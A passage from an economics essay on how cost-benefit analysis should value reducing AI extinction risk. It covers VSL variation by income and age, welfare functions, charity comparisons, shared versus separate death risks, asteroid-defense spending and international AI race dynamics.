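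Air pollution rules fall between these cases, since the people who pay and the people who benefit only partly overlap. In one of Sunstein's examples, poor people pay 49% of an $800 million cost and get 2% of a $1 billion benefit, so they lose. In another, they pay 51% of a $100 million cost and get 98% of a $2 billion benefit. Valued at their own VSL, their share of the benefit shrinks to a tenth, or $196 million, which is still nearly four times what they pay.

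With extinction risk, everyone gets the same cut in risk, so only the costs differ from person to person. Shulman and Thornley's AI program would cost $30 per American. If everyone paid that amount, a person with a VSL of $1 million would gain only if the program lowered their risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points. Someone with a VSL of $20 million would gain from a cut one-twentieth as large. Federal income taxes fall mainly on the rich, so poor people would probably pay much less than $30. But if the government required expensive safety testing and companies added the cost to the price of AI products, every user would pay the same increase, as in Sunstein's car example.

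A uniform VSL therefore removes the effect of income from the benefits but not from the costs. Distributional weights can correct both by multiplying each dollar of benefit or cost by a number that is higher for poorer people. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) supports these weights on the ground that a weighted dollar would represent the same amount of wellbeing at any income.

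The White House budget office included such weights in its November 2023 guidance and withdrew the guidance in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, objected that the guidance had shifted policy analysis from efficiency to redistribution. The utilitarian reply is that the unweighted sum already includes a judgment about distribution, because it is equivalent to using Negishi weights.

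Choosing weights that are consistent with the VSLs is harder. The 2023 guidance assumed that marginal utility falls by 1.4% when income rises by 1%, so a person with a quarter of the median income gets a weight of about 7. If an analyst also uses a uniform VSL, that person's life counts about seven times as much as the median person's. If VSL is proportional to income and the analyst uses the person's own VSL, the life still counts about 1.7 times as much. Even the smaller ratio makes no sense for two people who differ only in income, because it implies that the poorer one has more wellbeing to lose. The weights and the VSLs have to come from the same utility function, and current estimates of the two are inconsistent.

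Sunstein warns that weighting only the benefits can make matters worse. If poor people pay for their own safety, giving it a higher official value leads the government to make them buy more of it. He accepts that taxes may be the best way to redistribute income, but notes that this may be politically impossible.

### Old and young

A uniform VSL also differs from the utilitarian sum in ignoring age. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left and a 70-year-old has 15, and both consume the same amount each year and value money equally. If the 20-year-old would pay four times as much for the same cut in risk, it is because they have four times as much life to lose. A utilitarian would keep that difference, but a uniform VSL removes it along with the differences due to income.

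In practice, what people pay does not depend only on their remaining years. Older people often have savings and few years left to spend them, so a dollar may matter less to them. They may therefore pay nearly as much as a young person for a smaller gain in wellbeing, and a utilitarian sum would give their dollars less weight.

Economists and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's later leadership objected to the commission's attempt to count children's lives double. The commission's Federal Register notice quotes a 2023 comment from Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* adds that the commission worried about lawsuits.

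A uniform VSL undervalues children and overvalues the old, but for extinction these errors mostly cancel. The workers in VSL studies have about 40 years left on average, as does the world population, so the total is about right. A uniform VSL goes wrong when an agency compares extinction with a hazard that kills mainly old people. If victims of the other hazard lose ten years each, a utilitarian would count each death from extinction about four times as heavily, whereas a uniform VSL gives both deaths the same weight.

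### Replacing the VSL with a social welfare function

Adler and colleagues replace the money sum with a social welfare function, a formula that ranks policies by everyone's wellbeing. In their model, a person's utility is u(c) if alive and v(c) if dead, where v(c) allows for the value of leaving money to heirs. To a utilitarian, each unit of added survival probability is worth u(c) − v(c). Under the money sum, it is worth the VSL, which is the same difference divided by the person's expected marginal utility of money.

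They also consider prioritarian functions, which give extra weight to gains for the badly off. These sum g(U) instead of U, where g rises with utility but less and less steeply. A prioritarian can apply g ex ante, to each person's expected utility, or ex post, to the utility each person ends up with.

The four methods treat two people with different wealth, or different risks of dying, in different ways.

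| Method | Does protecting a richer person count for more? | Does protecting a person already at high risk count for more? |
|---|---|---|
| Money sum | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | No |
| Ex post prioritarian sum | Depends on g and the value of bequests | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian sum | Depends on g and the value of bequests | Yes |

Even the utilitarian sum places a higher value on protecting the richer person, because a richer life contains more wellbeing. In the two-person example, the ratio is 2 to 1. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the logarithm for g values both people's survival equally if they face the same risk and bequests have no value. If g is −1/U instead, the poorer person's survival is worth twice as much as the richer person's.

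An ex post prioritarian who ignores bequests always puts a higher value on protecting the richer of two people. Death leaves both equally badly off, so the richer one loses more.

The logarithmic version comes close to the equal treatment that people seem to want from a uniform VSL, but it also gives substantial weight to the costs. If each person in the example pays 0.02, the costs exceed the benefits by 5.5 to 1 in the logarithmic version and by 3.8 to 1 in the plain utilitarian sum.

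The last column of the table concerns people who may die of something else. Protecting them counts for more in the money sum, because a high risk of death raises a person's VSL, but not in the utilitarian sum. This causes no disagreement over a risk that everybody shares, because a high risk of extinction raises everyone's VSL by the same proportion.

A social welfare function requires the comparisons between people that Hicks refused to make, and someone has to choose u and g. Its advantage is that an official who disagrees with the 2-to-1 ratio can see which assumption produces it and try another.

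### Would poorer people take a bigger gamble on AI?

Jones points out that people with low consumption, in the poorest countries or in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. In his model, a year of life is worth six years' consumption to the average American, but nine months' to someone who consumes a quarter as much.

The difference is large enough to reverse his conclusions. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the richer person in the example would never switch the AI on. The poorer one would run it for about 12 years and accept a total extinction risk of 22%.

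The two people must share one decision, since extinction would kill both of them. Suppose an AI system would raise everyone's consumption by 10% and carry a one-time extinction risk of 3%. The richer person gains 0.10 and bears a risk priced at 0.18. The poorer person gains 0.025 and bears a risk priced at about 0.006. The money sum is −0.06, which counts against the system. In utility, the richer person loses 0.08 and the poorer one gains 0.31, so the utilitarian sum is positive and counts in favor of it.

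A utilitarian who cares about the poor may therefore accept more extinction risk than the money sum would justify. But this depends on the poor getting their share of the growth. Suppose a different system carries a 1% risk and raises only the richer person's consumption, by 7%. The money sum is positive, because the richer person gains slightly on balance and the poorer person would want little money for bearing the risk. The utilitarian sum is negative, because the poorer person's loss is about three times as large as the richer person's gain.

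The argument also depends on marginal utility falling steeply. With log utility, both people would turn down the first system. Jones's function gives negative utility below about $5,700 a year, so we can't use it to determine what the world's poorest people would accept.

### What else could the money buy?

A VSL of $10 million is far more than it costs to save a life in a poor country. GiveWell, an organization that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends four programs. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives their average cost per life saved from 2022 to 2024:

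- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria
- $4,500 for cash payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated
- $5,500 for mosquito nets

The $10 million that an American agency would spend to save one statistical life could therefore save between 1,800 and 2,900 lives. GiveWell (2021), on a page updated in November 2025, warns that its estimates are highly uncertain, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap.

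The gap has two parts. The $10 million is about 93 times the VSL of $107,000 in low-income countries, and that VSL is 19 to 31 times what these charities spend to save a life. Only the first part comes from measuring benefits in money. The second would remain even if an agency valued foreigners' lives at what those people would themselves pay. By that measure, mosquito nets are worth about 19 times their cost, while an American safety program that barely passes a cost-benefit test is worth what it costs. A national test misses this difference because it leaves foreigners out.

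By utilitarian standards, passing a national test shows only that a program is better for Americans than leaving them the money, and even that depends on who pays. The program could still be a worse use of the money than the alternatives.

AI safety does better in the comparison than most American programs because it protects everyone in the world, and there are about 25 people in the world for every American. If an AI safety program saves one American in expectation for every $10 million, it saves one person worldwide for every $400,000, which is still at least 70 times what the charities spend to save a life.

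AI safety work would have to reduce risk much more to match the charities than to pass the American test. At $5,000 per life, the charities would save 2 million people with $10 billion. An AI safety program that cost the same would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.024 percentage points to save as many in expectation. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, a reduction of 0.0009 percentage points was enough to pass the American test.

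Whether a program could realistically cut the risk by 0.024 percentage points depends mostly on how large the risk is. On Ord's estimate, that cut is about 2% of the AI risk over a decade, which a well-run program might achieve. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, so the program would have to remove about 80% of it.

The comparison with charities is fair only up to a certain amount of spending. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell 2026), which is about the same size as an AI program of $10 billion over a decade. But GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise as donors fill the best opportunities. About 4.3 million children under five die each year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If charities could save all of them for $5,000 each, it would cost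 about $22 billion a year, or a fourteenth of the $310 billion that Jones suggests spending on AI safety. Most of that $310 billion would therefore have to be compared with uses that save far fewer lives per dollar.

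## Is a shared risk of extinction worth the sum of separate death risks?

Two hypothetical threats face the 8.2 billion people alive today. The extinction threat has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The random-tenth threat is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity. Under either threat, each person has a 10% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 820 million.

If people care only about their own survival, the two threats are equally bad by the money sum. In the earlier example with a risk aversion of 2, a person would give up 37.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of death. They would give up the same amount under either threat, because their own prospects are the same.

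The sum of utilities gives the same answer. If death counts as zero, each person's expected utility under either threat is 90% of what the rest of their life would otherwise bring, so the two totals are equal. Harsanyi's theorem rules out any other answer because it requires society to be indifferent whenever every individual is.

At the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones says his model treats a shared risk of extinction as equivalent to separate risks of death. He adds that many people feel the two should not count equally, which could justify accepting less extinction risk than his model does. But some reasons for treating them differently make extinction look less bad than separate deaths.

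### Family, projects and inheritance

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly and can choose among four planes. One plane is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each still has a 3 in 4 chance of living, and if the plane crashes, none of them will be left to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

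The same reasoning implies that the extinction threat is less bad than the random-tenth threat. Someone with four close relatives has about a 31% chance of surviving and losing at least one of them under the random-tenth threat, compared with zero under the extinction threat.

Other relationships give people a reason to prefer separate risks to a shared one. The US President and Vice President avoid flying together because the country needs one of them to survive. A parent may similarly want at least one member of the family to live.

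Caring about other people does not by itself make the threats unequal. A parent who adds the value of a child's survival to the value of their own gets the same total in both cases, because the child also has a 90% chance of living. The threats differ only if the value of one person's survival depends on whether the other survives. Let g be the extra harm to the parent of outliving the child. Let h be the extra value the parent places on the child's survival if the parent dies, perhaps because the child will carry on the family. Under the random-tenth threat, each of these outcomes has a probability of about 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Under the extinction threat, neither can happen. For this parent, the extinction threat is therefore worse by

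0.09 × (h − g).

If the parent mainly fears outliving the child, this is negative and a shared risk of extinction is less bad than separate risks of death, but the shared risk is worse if the parent mainly wants to leave someone behind. A person's work can matter in the same way as a child. Someone who has spent decades on a cure or a family business may want others to continue it, and only extinction would make that impossible.

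Survivors of the threat that kills a random tenth of people would also live in a damaged world. Covid killed about 0.3% of Americans and cost the country nearly 4% of GDP, and this disaster would be about thirty times as deadly. If it made survivors' lives 5% worse, the utilitarian total would fall to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5% of its original level, which is as bad as a 14.5% risk of extinction.

Inheritance has the opposite effect. The simple derivation of the VSL assumed that money has no value to people after they die, but many want to leave something to their heirs. Such a person loses u(w) − v(w) in an ordinary death, where u(w) is the utility of living with wealth w and v(w) is the value they place on leaving it to heirs. They lose all of u(w) in extinction, because nobody is left to inherit. If v(w) is a fifth of u(w), a person with a VSL of $10 million for ordinary risks would have a VSL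 of $12.5 million for extinction. VSLs estimated from dangerous jobs are therefore somewhat too low to price extinction risk for people who care about their heirs.

An analyst could also add a premium for the horror of extinction. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Posner did this in one calculation for the year 2100, assuming 12 billion people and $28 million per life, for a total of $336 quadrillion. That is 560 times the $600 trillion he used for asteroids and collider accidents. Such a premium belongs in a sum of willingness to pay only if people would pay it.

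### Diamond's objection and Keeney's conflict

Some critics reject the equality even when people care only about their own survival. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben live, in one of three ways.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Split fate | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ann dies, Ben lives |
| Fixed victim | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ann lives, Ben dies |

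The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases, so a utilitarian sum with equal weights rates them the same. Peter Diamond objected to this kind of result in 1967. His example concerned a prize, but his reasoning also applies here. Letting chance decide who dies is better than fixing the victim in advance, because it gives Ben a fair chance of surviving.

Diamond's objection gives no reason to prefer a shared fate to a split one, or the reverse, because Ann and Ben have equal chances in both. It therefore doesn't make a risk of extinction better or worse than the death of a random tenth of humanity. The objection would matter if a government could choose which tenth to expose.

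Harsanyi's defenders have two main replies to Diamond. Broome argues that unfairness can count as a harm to the person who suffers it. If Ben is worse off for never having had a chance, his utility should already reflect that. Others argue that valuing fair chances leads to inconsistency. Once Ben has lost the coin toss, it seems fair to toss again, and then again. Diamond's supporters answer that one toss is enough if society takes into account the chances people have already had.

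In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney found that distributing risk fairly can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. If Ben is certain to die and Ann is safe, there will be exactly one death. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. Keeney showed that when risks are independent, sharing them more equally always makes the number of deaths less predictable.

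This has a surprising implication for anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths. Let one death have a badness of 1 and two deaths a badness of b. The equal risks are better than Ben's certain death only if

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × b < 1,

so b must be less than 2. Two deaths together must be less than twice as bad as one. Applied to the whole population, the same preference makes everyone's death less than ten times as bad as the death of a tenth, so the extinction threat is the better one. A person who wants to avoid catastrophes ranks the threats the other way. They have to hold that the first survivors matter more than later ones.

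In practice, the conflict between sharing risk fairly and avoiding deaths together is less severe for extinction. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict depends on how people's risks are related. Suppose Ann has a 50% risk of dying and Ben an independent 25% risk, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. Changing both risks to 37.5% is fairer. The chance that both die then falls to zero if at most one of them can die, but rises to 37.5% if they always die together.

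Everyone already bears the extinction threat equally, so replacing it with the random-tenth threat would not make anyone's chances less fair. The conflict would return if a government built a shelter for a few people and reserved the places for officials, but assigning the places by lottery would restore equal chances.

### Fleurbaey's case for a shared fate

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) takes into account how equal each possible outcome leaves people. For each outcome, he finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighting each by the probability of its outcome.

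For example, suppose life has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. One way to penalize inequality is to average the square roots of people's wellbeing and square the result. If a tenth of humanity dies, the average square root is 0.9, and squaring it gives 0.81. Under a 10% threat of extinction, the value is 1 if everyone lives and 0 if everyone dies, so the average is 0.9. The extinction threat is therefore better, and the risk of extinction would have to rise to 19% for the two to be equally bad.

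The square root is only an illustration, but any aversion to inequality in this method favors a shared fate, because extinction leaves no gap between the living and the dead. For small risks, the square-root version makes extinction about half as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths. The prioritarian formulas of Adler and colleagues, however, treat shared and separate risks equally.

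Fleurbaey defends his result by appealing to what society knows in advance. Under the random-tenth threat, it knows everything except who the victims will be, and their identities should not affect an impartial judgment. It knows that the outcome will be very unequal, so it has a reason to override people's indifference. When everyone will share the same fate, he sees no such reason. He suspects that people who find a shared catastrophe worse are worrying about whether future generations will exist.

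Harsanyi's defenders can reply that each person's prospects are the same under both threats, so it is unclear for whose sake society should prefer one. Fleurbaey himself proves a result that supports them. The table shows Ann's and Ben's wellbeing under three policies, again depending on a coin toss.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gambles | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 2 |
| Only Ann gambles | Ann 4.01, Ben 2 | Ann 0.01, Ben 2 |
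| Both gamble | Ann 2.99, Ben 2.99 | Ann 0.99, Ben 0.99 |

If only Ann gambles, her expected wellbeing is 2.01, and Ben is unaffected. That seems better than if neither gambles. If both gamble, each has an expected wellbeing of 1.99, which is worse for both of them than if neither gambles. So it should be better for Ann to gamble alone than for both to gamble. Yet whether the coin lands heads or tails, a society that dislikes inequality enough prefers the result of both gambling.

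Fleurbaey proves that only a rule that ranks policies by a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, avoids this contradiction. He calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. Any other rule must let Ben's wellbeing affect whether Ann should gamble, even though her gamble doesn't affect him. If such a rule includes past generations, whether people alive today should gamble could depend on how well their ancestors lived. Fleurbaey thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, because people may reasonably worry about ending up worse off than their ancestors. Still, the example gives supporters of Harsanyi's approach a good reason to treat shared and separate deaths alike.

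### How do people judge shared deaths?

Surveys offer little support for the idea that people generally find shared deaths worse than separate ones. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose among risks to others' lives. In 13, respondents preferred the option with the more catastrophic distribution of deaths. In three, they preferred to avoid catastrophe, and the other three results were mixed.

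In a well-known study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would lead to exactly 400 deaths, and the other had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. When the question described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. In a later study whose question mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain result. Preferences that change this much with the wording are weak evidence for how a government should price extinction.

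Other designs have also produced conflicting results. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), by Hammerton and two colleagues, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with independent risks for everyone in it. In the version with 100 people, 100 of 118 respondents preferred the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

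Transport studies cover more familiar dangers. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the opposite. By contrast, a study of nuclear accidents found that people wanted to avoid large disasters. Dread and a lack of control may explain the difference, and both would also apply to AI.

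All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The results may reflect a reluctance to condemn anyone to certain death, or an inability to feel the difference between large numbers. They don't show how people would value the loss of everyone.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

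In the basic version of the question, few people did.

| Sample | Number who answered | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| British public | 213 | 23% |
| American public | 144 | 19% |
| Oxford students | 65 | 37% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 28 | 86% |

The British figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people that survivors would have a very good future. It rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, though the rise in the American sample was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the basic question focus on the immediate victims.

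The basic result is consistent with adding up deaths, but it doesn't confirm that people do so. The first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, so a person would choose the second only if they thought the last deaths were, on average, more than four times as bad as the earlier ones. Someone who thinks they are three times as bad would still choose the first step, even though they consider extinction 40% worse than the simple sum of deaths. The question therefore detects only a large premium for extinction.

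### What does asteroid defense imply about the value of a life?

Actual spending avoids some of the problems with surveys. In her 2025 discussion of Jones, Chevalier looks at what the United States pays to protect itself from asteroids. Like AI, an asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that prevents the disaster protects other countries too.

She starts with an annual probability of 1 in 700,000 for an asteroid that might cause civilization to collapse. A smaller asteroid that could destroy a city has an annual probability of 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she multiplies that figure by 0.02 and adds the two:

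1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year.

In 2022, NASA's DART mission successfully changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved the total risk. Over ten years, that lowers it by 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, the program saves 4,080 expected lives. She puts its cost generously at $3 billion, so the implied value is

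$3 billion / 4,080 ≈ $0.74 million per life,

which she gives as about $0.75 million. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark from Jones's model.

Chevalier presents this as a rough calculation, and the result depends heavily on her assumptions. Her method treats a strike on one city as if it killed every American. If it killed a million people instead, the program would save about 2,430 expected lives, and the implied value would rise to $1.2 million. A large asteroid would also be much harder to deflect than the one DART hit. If the program removed only a tenth of the risk from large asteroids instead of half, the implied value would be about $6 million, close to the benchmark. But Chevalier counts only ten years of a permanent reduction in risk. Counting 40 years, with her other figures unchanged, would lower the value to about $0.18 million.

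A low cost per life also doesn't prove that the country places a low value on life. Spending shows the most a government would pay only if it turned down further protection at a similar price. Chevalier therefore assumes constant returns, so that another $3 billion would have reduced the risk by as much as the first. She acknowledges that returns may have been worse, which would raise the implied value, but she still thinks the country probably spends too little by the standard of the VSL.

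### Why might governments spend so little?

One of Chevalier's explanations is that people really consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Recent surveys give this some support. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans said extinction within a century would be bad, while about a quarter called it neither good nor bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

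But in the same research, a survey of 185 Americans found that the median respondent thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and wanted it to spend 11%. Chevalier also cites a 2023 Pew poll in which 60% wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Respondents didn't have to pay for the spending they supported, so their answers are weaker evidence than a tax people agreed to pay. Still, the answers make it hard to believe that most of the public puts a very low value on preventing extinction.

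Chevalier also suggests that the public may misjudge small probabilities, but people don't seem to underestimate the overall risk of extinction. The median American in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues put it at 5% this century, while Chevalier's figure for a civilization-threatening asteroid works out to about 1 in 7,000 per century. People's priorities also barely depend on the probabilities they give, which may be the larger problem.

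In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 20%. When the researchers asked first about a threat to a city of one million people, the median fell to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over health care or education than before. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either. Chevalier expects the public to have even more trouble judging AI spending, because the probability of an AI disaster is subjective.

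Her remaining explanation is that countries free-ride on one another. Suppose ten countries would each gain $10 billion from a safety program that costs $30 billion. The program is worth $100 billion in total, but no country would pay for it alone. If all ten agreed to split the cost equally, each would pay $3 billion and come out $7 billion ahead. But a country that left the agreement while the others went ahead would pay nothing and still gain the full $10 billion.

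Spending on asteroid defense fits this pattern internationally. Hera, Europe's follow-up mission to DART, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person as the United States, and VSL estimates for Europe are also about half as high. Other countries spend almost nothing.

However, free-riding does not easily explain the $0.75 million. That calculation counts only American lives, so even a government that ignored everyone else should keep spending until the cost per American life saved reaches the American VSL. The United States might hold back if it expected other countries to pay, but few of them do. Free-riding better explains why the world as a whole spends so little.

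AI adds a second problem, because a country that holds back can lose money and power. Chevalier warns that if the United States limited its AI development, other countries might take more risks to get ahead. Poorer countries would have a stronger reason to do so, since the extra income would be worth more to them.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe may not deter countries racing to release AI. Suppose a country's rival is about to release an AI system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the country waits, it bears that 10% risk and loses the race. If it releases an equally dangerous system first, it bears the same risk but has a chance of winning. The expected loss from extinction is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice, however highly the country values its citizens' lives.

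The argument depends on the risk being the same whatever the country does. If waiting would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, the United States could expect to save 6.8 million American lives by waiting. At $10 million each, they are worth $68 trillion, about twice the country's annual GDP. That would be a strong reason to wait, unless winning is worth even more. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries can agree to be careful before the race begins if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

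Tan proposes two ways to slow a race that has already started. One is to make developers liable for the harm, but in the two-country model the liability has to reach twice the cost of the catastrophe to each country, which is more than any company could pay. The other is to share the winner's gains with the loser, so that losing the race is less bad. This would weaken the reason to race even without agreement on the value of a life.
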